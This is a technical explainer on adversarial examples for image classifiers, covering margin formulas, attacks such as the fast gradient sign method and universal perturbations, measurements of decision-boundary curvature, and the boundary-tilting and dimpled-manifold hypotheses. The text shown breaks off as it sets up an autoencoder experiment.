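# Adversarial examples and the geometry of decision boundaries: could a better boundary remove them?

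## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to blame the decision boundary?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then shifts the colour values by amounts too small to see, and the network labels the picture as some other animal, often with high confidence. People have built adversarial examples for malware detectors and speech recognisers too, but most of the research concerns image classifiers.

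A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class. One partly correct explanation of adversarial examples is that the borders between these regions run too close to the data, and that better-placed borders would remove the problem. This explanation combines claims that rest on very different evidence.

### The discovery

Attackers were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the research back to 2004, when two groups got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the e-mails.

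In 2013 Christian Szegedy and six co-authors looked for the smallest changes to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it. They chose a wrong class, then used a standard numerical optimiser to find approximately the nearest image that the network assigned to that class, keeping every pixel value within its legal range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that the search succeeded reliably and that on some datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet, nobody could tell the altered image from the original by eye. It also reports that the same altered image often fooled other networks that had different designs or were trained on different images.

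The result surprised people because these networks classified most new photographs correctly, even with added random noise of the same size as the adversarial change. These findings are compatible because test accuracy is an average over natural images and a noise test is an average over random directions, while an adversarial example is the worst case over all directions. The harmful directions can make up too small a share of the total for random sampling to find. The appendix to *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) has the same argument in reverse, that if damaging changes were common, a few samples of random noise would include one. Later measurements contradict what Szegedy and co-authors suspected, which was that errors lie in isolated pockets scattered among the correctly classified images.

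### Boundaries, margins and budgets

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, such as deer, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. We can treat this list as a point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

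*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The network's answer changes only at the points in this set where i and j have the two highest scores, because a tie between lower-scoring classes doesn't affect the answer. Below, "decision boundary" means only those points.

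The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule for the size of a change, and Serban and colleagues describe the usual ones. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Some attacks use L0, the count of changed numbers. If intensities run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three. Changing all 3,072 values by 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image file, has size 3,072 in L0, about 0.22 in L2 and about 0.004 in L∞.

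The attacker's budget ε is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so in practice researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

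A formal definition of an adversarial example needs a way to decide whether a classifier is wrong about an altered image. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use a ground-truth classifier, which represents how a person would label any input, including a slightly corrupted one. An adversarial example to x is a point x′ within the allowed distance of x that has the same true class as x, where the trained classifier is right about x and wrong about x′. Requiring the same true class excludes changes that actually turn a 3 into an 8. Robust accuracy lacks this requirement and treats the original label as correct for every point within the allowed distance, which makes sense only when that distance is too small to change what the picture shows.

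These definitions give a precise meaning to blaming the boundary. A classifier fails on an input under attack either because it was already wrong, or because it was right and a point it labels differently lies within the budget. So clean accuracy minus robust accuracy is exactly the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a related result for two classes. A classifier's error under attack, minus the lowest error any classifier could reach on unaltered inputs, equals its ordinary excess error plus the probability that an input falls within ε of the boundary, up to a factor of two. That probability depends on where the boundary runs and where the inputs fall, but not on the labels.

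Paiton and colleagues estimate from 100 test images that the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network, which is 95% on clean images, drops to 51% under adversarial perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.1, to 2% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by a little over two 8-bit steps.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the margin has an exact formula, which shows how changes that small can be enough. Take two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. If there is instead one linear score per class, the difference between any two scores has the same form as f.

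Suppose the attacker adds η to the input. The score changes by w·η, so the input reaches the boundary when w·η = −f(x). The smallest attack is the shortest η that satisfies this equation.

In the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·η| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖η‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the straight-line length of the weight list. Therefore

L2 distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

and the attacker achieves it by moving straight along w, with η = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

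In the L∞ norm no single number may change by more than some amount δ. The best the attacker can do is change every number by exactly δ, each in whichever direction pushes the score the right way. The score then moves by δ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is written ‖w‖₁. Therefore

L∞ distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

with η = −f(x) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁.

If d = 3,072 and every weight is +1 or −1, then ‖w‖₁ = 3,072 and ‖w‖₂ = √3,072 ≈ 55.4. A score of 12 is ordinary here, since colour values that varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 would give scores a standard deviation of about 14. For an image with that score, the L∞ distance to the boundary is 12/3,072 ≈ 0.0039, just under one 8-bit step. Moving every colour value by one step, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by 3,072/255 ≈ 12.05 and flips the answer. The L2 distance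 is 12/55.4 ≈ 0.22, while the image itself, as a list of numbers, has a length of about 31.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each colour value goes up or down a step, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 55.4/255 ≈ 0.22. The attacker's change moves it about 55 times as far, a factor of √d. Moving the score by 12 with coin tosses would require changing every colour value by about 55 steps, which would visibly ruin the picture.

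Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a logistic regression, a linear model, that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the weights' signs. That is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them easily. In a separate test on a nonlinear network, they found that random noise, a poor attack, is also a poor defence. The network misclassified 89% of adversarial digits after ordinary training, 86% to 90% after training on noisy digits, and 18% after training on adversarial ones.

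High dimension alone does not guarantee a small margin. Suppose instead that every colour value in the image leaned by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign. The score would be about 307 and the L∞ margin 0.1, or 25 steps, and adding more pixels of the same kind would not shrink it. The margin depends on how large the score is compared with ‖w‖₁, and training affects that through its choice of w.

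Near any given input, a linear function often approximates a deep network well. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this to estimate the margin. It replaces each score by its linear approximation at the current point, computes the distance to every rival class with the formula above, steps to the nearest of these approximate boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. The steps may not add up to the shortest route, so the length of the total change is an upper bound on the margin. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, the average change was 0.2% of the image's length.

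### Three claims in one hypothesis

"Adversarial examples exist because the decision boundary is in the wrong place" contains three claims: the boundary is too close to ordinary inputs, a better boundary exists, and a model could learn it.

Closeness is the claim that the boundary passes near the data. This is true by definition wherever an adversarial example exists. The classifier gives different answers at the two ends of a straight line from the original input x to the adversarial example x′. Its scores vary continuously, so somewhere along the line the two highest scores are equal, and that point is on the boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) treats an adversarial example as a nearby point on the other side of the boundary. Saying that the boundary is close therefore restates the problem without yet explaining it.

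Availability is the claim that training put the boundary where it is even though a boundary farther from the data would have classified them just as well. This claim could be false, but it is true in a small example that also introduces two common terms. Let all the data of one class sit at the point (1, 0) in the plane and all the data of the other at (−1, 0). A classifier with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 has a vertical boundary and an L2 margin of 1. A classifier with w = (0.1, 0.995) and b = 0 also makes no errors, but its boundary is nearly horizontal and its margin is 0.1. The data vary only along the horizontal axis, which represents the data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. The vertical direction is an off-manifold direction, one along which natural data hardly vary. The tilted classifier is vulnerable because it puts most of its weight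 on that direction, and no test on natural data would reveal the fault. Petersen and Zech construct a similar example in any number of dimensions, where a classifier has the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs but every one of those inputs has an adversarial example. For real images, some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes from earlier work.

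When classes blend gradually into one another, the more distant boundary may not exist. Zhang and colleagues consider a case where the most probable label switches in a region with plentiful data. A classifier that ignores the switch makes ordinary errors on one side of it, while one that follows the switch leaves every input within ε of it open to attack. Even the adversarial Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors under attack, cannot avoid both problems.

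The availability claim is easier to establish for a finite training set. Petersen and Zech prove that some network classifies every training point correctly and has no adversarial example within half the distance between the closest pair of oppositely labelled points, measured from any training point. No boundary could guarantee more, since it has to pass between that pair. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* extends this picture to whole classes, with each class on its own manifold, a minimum distance between manifolds, and the perfect boundary midway between them. But Petersen and Zech's theorem covers only the training points, and its network may be very wide, on the order of d times the number of those points.

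Learnability is the claim that a feasible amount of data is enough to find the better boundary, so that it holds for new images too. A robust boundary could exist but need more images to learn than anyone will ever have. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early that a large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but the theorem behind this fact doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find that function.

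Each of these claims needs different evidence. A single successful attack proves closeness for that input, and researchers have millions of such attacks. Attacks on one network cannot refute availability, because another network might have withstood them. Refuting it requires a theorem about every possible classifier, and such theorems need assumptions about the data. Several rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested key assumptions and found that they fail in practice. Assessing learnability requires bounds on the number of examples needed, as well as the results of training so far. Poor results are hard to interpret, because the cause could be too few images, too small a network or a poor training method.

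Paiton and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network of the same design that had been trained on adversarially altered images. At an L2 budget of 0.5, where the standard network classified no images correctly, this one classified an estimated 65% correctly, though its clean accuracy was 91% instead of 95%. So a network could learn a boundary farther from most of these images. The dispute is over whether a better boundary could also protect the remaining images, or protect against larger budgets.

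## What does the boundary look like around real images?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the first guess about the boundary's shape when they reported the discovery of adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They suggested that these examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They compared the set of adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. Their evidence was that random noise caused far fewer errors than smaller, deliberate changes. They altered handwritten digits until a small network got all of them wrong, which took an average change of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

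The guess is that adversarial examples are isolated because they are rare, but their rarity only means that random noise seldom produces one. The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally right, because a network's scores vary continuously. If a wrong class has the highest score at some point, with no tie, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. The ball could still be tiny, so we need to measure its size.

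Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether adversarial examples lie in isolated regions of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They paired a natural image with an adversarial example that the network assigned to the same class, and looked for a path between the two that never left that class. Their algorithm tries a straight line first. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats the process on each half of the path. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs. They checked each path only at sampled points, so they could have missed a narrow gap, but the result suggests an adversarial example usually belongs to the same connected region as real members of the wrong class.

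### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

In the linear example above, a worst-case change moved the score √d times as far as coin-toss noise of the same size. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a version of this for L2 distances and extends it to boundaries that are not perfectly flat.

For a flat boundary the argument is short. Let r be the margin of an image, and let n be the direction, of length 1, that leads straight to the boundary. Moving a distance t in a random direction v, also of length 1, brings the image closer to the boundary by t(v·n). The squares of v's d components add up to 1, so its component along n typically has a size of about 1/√d. The image therefore reaches the boundary when t/√d ≈ r, which gives

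length of noise needed ≈ √d × r

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so a margin of 0.2 gives a noise length of 55.4 × 0.2 ≈ 11. Noise of that length changes each colour value by about 51 steps, much as in the linear example. The formula gives only the order of magnitude for any single draw, because v·n varies and half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. Noise of length 11 would cross a flat boundary about one time in six.

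The rarity of errors under random noise is therefore not evidence that the errors lie in small pockets. The wrong answers behind a flat boundary fill half of the space, yet random noise of length 1, five times the margin in this example, would cross that boundary less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also consider an attacker who picks the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The attacker then needs a change of length about √(d/m) × r. With 31 of the 3,072 dimensions, or 1%, the length falls from 11 to about 2, so an attack can be mostly random and still fairly small.

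For curved boundaries, they prove that the same formula holds up to constant factors if the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. The largest radius that fits everywhere must be at least 5d/m times the margin, and somewhat more when m is small. With m = 31 and a margin of 0.2, the radius must be at least about 100, nearly twice the diagonal of the range of possible images. Nobody can check this over an entire boundary, so they drew two-dimensional slices and tested the formula's predictions. In the slices, the boundary looked almost straight except where the borders of different classes met.

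The predictions were accurate. With m at 1% of d, the measured distance, averaged over 1,000 images, was 1.04 times the predicted one for two ImageNet networks, 1.05 times for a digit classifier and 1.10 times for a CIFAR-10 network. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derived similar bounds for other kinds of random noise and found that they were also accurate for deep networks.

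### One change that fools a network on most images

The formula describes one image at a time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that the boundaries around different images also have something in common. A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters a network's answer on most images. They built one by starting with no change and going through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed to alter an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the total to fit the size limit.

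A single perturbation built from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing each colour value by at most 10 steps, altered the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. Even 500 training images, fewer than one per class, gave a perturbation that worked on more than 30% of new images. A perturbation built for the VGG-19 network altered at least 53% of labels on each of the five other networks.

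A universal perturbation about 4% as long as a typical image altered 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while a random vector of the same length altered 10%. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, any fixed perturbation would act like noise on most images and would have to be about ten times as long to alter as many labels. The boundaries must therefore share directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for these by fitting a 100-dimensional subspace to the directions from each image to its nearest boundary point. A random vector from this subspace, again of the same length, altered the labels of 38% of images not used in the fitting.

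The gap between 38% and 85% partly reflects the algorithm's choice of a good direction within the subspace. But Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, argue that shared directions are not enough to explain how short universal perturbations can be if the boundaries are flat. When the directions to flat boundaries span m dimensions, their analysis guarantees only a perturbation about √m times as long as the margin. In deep networks m was usually larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed perturbation was much longer than those found in practice.

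Their answer is that the boundary curves around the image. Imagine an image inside a sphere of radius 10, at a distance of 0.2 from the surface. Someone who moves parallel to the nearest piece of a flat boundary never meets it, but on the sphere they hit the surface after a distance of about √(2 × 10 × 0.2) = 2. If the boundaries near most images curve in this way along the same directions, a random combination of those directions will fool the network on most images. In units of the margin, the required length is roughly

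1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

where κ is the curvature, the reciprocal of the radius, and m is now the number of shared curved directions. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out in restating the argument, tighter curvature allows a shorter perturbation.

Measurements support the claim that a network's boundary curves in the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues examined the boundaries of two small networks near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. They extracted 200 common curved directions from 100 training images, and the boundary also curved strongly along the leading ones near images they had not used. A random vector has 25% of its length in the subspace these 200 directions span, compared with 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations and about 10% for the difference between two natural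 images. So natural images differ mostly in directions other than those in which the network is vulnerable.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, notes that how easily an image can be attacked depends on its distance to the boundary. Curvature does not by itself make an image vulnerable, although the review notes that curved directions and vulnerable directions tend to coincide in neural networks.

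### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues have made the most detailed measurements so far. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that both their ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label and kept every colour value within its legal range. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The search is greedy, meaning it fixes each direction before looking for the next.

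Some earlier researchers chose perpendicular directions and then cut off any colour values that went out of range, which tilts the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 handwritten digits, no pair of directions was still perpendicular.

The table shows how many of 100 images had the boundary within a given L2 distance along the first direction and along the tenth. The counts follow from the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report.

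| L2 distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary is nearly as close in the tenth direction as in the first. Every image has at least ten perpendicular directions that cross the boundary within a distance of 0.5. The changes needed to cross it are hard to see even along the 50th direction. For the adversarially trained network, they become noticeable at about the 20th.

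The boundary could still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first few directions, found the boundary along each by bisection, and repeated this for larger and larger subspaces. The average distance to the boundary rose smoothly with the number of dimensions, but less than proportionally, and it rose fastest over the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the chosen directions. A larger network of a different design gave similar results, and the training method mattered much more than the network.

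They conclude that their measurements refute two older hypotheses: that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues proposed, and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary, as a 2019 paper proposed. The evidence against protrusions is good, since random directions would usually miss a thin spike. The evidence against pockets is less direct, because the experiment measured the distance to the boundary but not how far the region behind it extends. The connected paths on CaffeNet are better evidence against pockets. Both results are compatible with noise being harmless, because a random vector has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space.

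The greedy search gives upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, since a better optimiser might find shorter changes. The claim that the boundary is close still holds, because the true distances are at most this large. The comparison between the two networks is less reliable, because the search may overestimate the distance more for one than for the other.

The discarded samples are a bigger problem. Paiton and colleagues left out random directions that met the boundary only outside the legal range of colour values. In some subspaces this removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. When the boundary is far away in some direction, a line in that direction is more likely to leave the legal range first, so the discarded distances were probably longer than average. The boundary between the 50 directions is therefore likely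 to be farther away, and perhaps less smooth, than it appears from the averages. This doesn't affect the table, which uses only the directions that the search found.

A hundred images from one dataset is also a small sample, and the results for handwritten digits were different. For more than 95% of 500 digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In six-dimensional subspaces around the digits, 90% of the ordinary network's random directions left the legal range of pixel values. Digit images are almost pure black and white, so most of their pixels are already at the edge of that range.

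### Which way does the boundary bend?

Fifty perpendicular directions are hard to reconcile with a flat boundary. If the first direction meets a flat surface at a right angle, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to that surface and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image has nine rival classes, and nine flat surfaces would allow at most nine such directions. The boundary must therefore bend or fold around the image.

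Paiton and colleagues measured the bending with the shape operator. As a point moves along a curved surface, the direction perpendicular to the surface turns, and the shape operator gives the rate of turning for each direction of movement. Its eigenvalues, the principal curvatures, are the rates along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. A sphere of radius R has a curvature of 1/R in every direction, while a saddle has one positive and one negative principal curvature. The boundary in a 3,072-dimensional space has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and their average is the mean curvature.

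The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary it is viewed from. Paiton and colleagues call the curvature positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as the sphere did in the example above, and negative where it bends away. For 50 of the images, they measured the curvature at the boundary points along the first ten directions. Every point had curvatures of both signs. For the ordinary network, the mean curvature was usually negative, as were the averages within the subspace of the ten directions. The boundary curved more strongly in that subspace than in random ones. The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, especially close to the images.

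A negative mean is compatible with the explanation of universal perturbations, which requires positive curvature only along most directions in some shared subspace. A few dozen positive directions can coexist with a negative average over 3,071. Fawzi and colleagues, who include the main proponents of the explanation, had already reported a negative average near natural images in 2017. Paiton and colleagues also studied a different subspace, made up of the directions in which the boundary is closest to one image, while the explanation concerns directions that many images share. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the explanation, but it doesn't test it either. A proper test would measure signed curvature along the shared directions in the same networks.

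A further puzzle is that a boundary that bends away from the image should be harder to reach in perpendicular directions. A star whose sides bulge inwards would fit both findings. Its boundary is nearest to the centre at the middle of each side, where it bends away, but there are sides in every direction, and the points of the star reach far out between them. The cross-sections in which the boundary runs much farther out between the chosen directions look somewhat like this, but nobody has shown that the regions have this shape in general.

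Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, which would cast doubt on the older measurements. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose curvatures are known. One formula, which projects the matrix of second derivatives onto the surface, had an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. This error looks harmless, because the formula returns the nine correct curvatures plus a zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. If that zero is compared with an expected value of 1, the average error over the ten values is exactly 0.1. The same calculation reproduces the errors they report for this formula at other sizes and dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues used a formula of this type and kept only the nonzero values. However, their printed formula lacks a normalising factor, and if their code also lacked it, their numbers would be wrong.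 Both groups found a negative average curvature.

### Noise on either side of the boundary

Random noise can also reveal this bending, without computing derivatives. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) add random noise to an image and count how often the network's answer stays the same. They define the image's persistence as the largest noise level up to which the network gives at least 70% of the noisy copies the same label as the original.

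Researchers took a photograph that the network VGG-16 labels a goldfinch and an adversarial version that it labels an indigo bunting, another bird. They measured persistence at points along the straight line between the two images. Persistence dropped abruptly where the line crossed the boundary. A flat boundary would not cause such a drop, because two points at equal distances on either side of it would have equal persistence. The goldfinch class must therefore take up more than half of the space around the crossing point.

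Negative mean curvature would have this effect, and in high dimensions a little of it is enough. Suppose the mean curvature at a point on the boundary is −0.01, the same magnitude as on a sphere of radius 100, and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the point's 3,072 colour values. The boundary bends away only slightly in each direction, but the 3,071 small contributions add up. About 94% of the noisy copies land on the image's own side, compared with 50% for a flat boundary. The boundary curves around an adversarial example just across it, so moderate noise tends to push the example back to the image's side.

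Across many attacks on goldfinch images, average persistence on VGG-16 was 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. On the older network AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. These averages are weaker evidence of curvature than the measurements along the line, since an adversarial example may have low persistence only because the attack left it close to the boundary. The pattern also depends on the network. On handwritten digits, adversarial examples had much lower persistence than natural images for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but higher persistence for networks without hidden layers. Fooling those networks took such large changes that the altered digits ended up deep inside the wrong class.

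Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which such lines cross the boundary. Lines between two natural images and lines from natural to adversarial images both tended to cross at a slant, though the lines to adversarial images came closer to a right angle.

### How much boundary is there?

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko instead measure the total size of the boundary near the data. In a 3,072-dimensional space the boundary has 3,071 dimensions, so its "volume" is the counterpart of the surface area of an ordinary object. Computing this volume directly is impractical, so they estimate it using a formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939, which implies that the volume of a thin layer around a surface is close to the layer's thickness times the surface area. They draw random points in small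 cubes around the training images and calculate the share that lie within a tiny distance of the boundary. The error of this estimate depends on the number of points, not on the dimension.

They trained small networks on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and varied the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training to prevent overfitting. For convolutional networks, the volume near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best clean accuracy. The volume in the areas between classes generally rose with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern.

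The method uses a fast one-step attack to decide whether a point is near the boundary, so its estimate is too low when the attack misses a nearby boundary. The results also concern accuracy on unaltered images. A boundary can have a small volume and still run close to every image, as the tilted line in the two-point example did, so these measurements do not show that the networks with less boundary had larger margins.

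## Why might training leave the boundary so close to the data?

The measurements show that the boundary runs close to most images in dozens of directions, but not why. Researchers have proposed several ways training could produce such a boundary even though a better one exists. Most involve off-manifold directions.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a trained network is almost linear around an image, tiny changes to the image add up as they do for a linear classifier.

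On this account an attacker doesn't need to search for an adversarial example. It should be enough to compute the gradient once, meaning the rate at which the network's loss changes with each colour value, and then move every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

This attack, the fast gradient sign method, raised one network's error rate on CIFAR-10 images to 87%. It changed each colour value by 0.1, where the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97%. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that radial basis function networks, which are much less linear, were less vulnerable.

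Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that high dimension alone need not shrink the margin, because extra pixels can raise the score as well as the attacker's influence over it. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and then on copies enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a change of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both changes are about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

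They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, changing each of its 5,000 pixels by 0.5. A person would also call the result halfway between the classes.

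In both experiments, the extra pixels carry information about the class. If they held only noise and the classifier still gave them weight, adding them would increase the attacker's effect more than it increased the score. Linearity therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why training would put weight on pixels or directions that carry little information about the class.

### A boundary that leans

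Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the boundary separates the data well but leans along a direction in which the data hardly vary, as in the earlier two-point example. Adding some spread to the data in that example shows how far the boundary can lean before accuracy suffers.

Suppose two equally common classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Around each centre, both coordinates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 horizontally and 0.001 vertically. The boundary is a line through the origin with weights (cos θ, sin θ), so it is vertical when the tilt θ is zero. The L2 margin at either centre is cos θ, by the formula for linear classifiers.

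| Tilt θ | Margin at the class centres | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 89.9° | 0.0017 | 92.4% | 0% |

By 89° the margin has shrunk by 98% and robust accuracy has fallen to zero, while clean accuracy has hardly moved.

Tanay and Griffin give a general formula for normally distributed data centred on the boundary. Let r be the standard deviation along the tilting direction divided by the standard deviation along the original one. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classifier's answer on a share of the data equal to

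[arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)] / π

With r = 0.001, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the answers. If r is zero, no tilt below 90° changes any answer.

This shows that a tilted boundary can be accurate, but not why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with noise, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between the classes. With regularisation, which penalises large weights and so allows a few training images to be misclassified, the weights pointed within 3° of the line between the two class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted every corrupted image by using accidental patterns in the noise, and the angle rose to 87°. The adversarial changes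 became barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

The same thing happened with real digits. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, the angle rose from 4° to 83°, and at the weakest settings the test error rose too. A moderate tilt helped, because the line between the class averages isn't the best direction for telling 3s from 7s. Any further tilt only fitted noise in the training set.

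Regularisation helped only when it acted on the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin also trained on whitened digits, which they had rescaled so that every direction had the same variance, greatly magnifying the directions that originally had the least. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could flip its answer. This was partly an artefact, because some of the magnified variance was only rounding error. Still, a deep network also transforms its input many times, so a penalty on its weights may be only weakly related to distances between images.

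The evidence for tilting comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that something similar happens in deep networks, and the angle they use has no obvious counterpart for a curved boundary.

### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a mechanism for curved boundaries. They picture the natural images as a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube, with cats and guacamoles scattered across it. They argue that training produces a boundary that is itself a nearly horizontal sheet, lying almost on top of the first, rather than the obvious vertical walls between the two kinds of image. This boundary dips just below the cats and rises just above the guacamoles.

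Shamir and colleagues describe two phases of training. In the first, the network starts with a randomly placed boundary. Where the boundary passes above the image sheet, all the images below it are on the same side, so some are misclassified. Each training step pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images, which means downwards where it is above the sheet and upwards where it is below. The boundary therefore moves closer to the images, which they call clinging. In the slower second phase, the boundary forms shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. If the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, the dimples can be very shallow, which makes the labels easier to fit but leaves every image a tiny distance from the boundary.

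This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise. The attacker moves off the sheet of natural images, and not along it towards guacamoles.

Shamir and colleagues saw this behavior in small two-layer networks trained on data lying on a line in the plane or on a plane in three-dimensional space. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fluctuated. That fits the model, although the distance was already small before training began.

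They also tested whether attacks leave the manifold. For each dataset, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code gave them the on-manifold directions near each image. They then ran the same gradient attack without restriction, with only off-manifold steps, and with only on-manifold steps.

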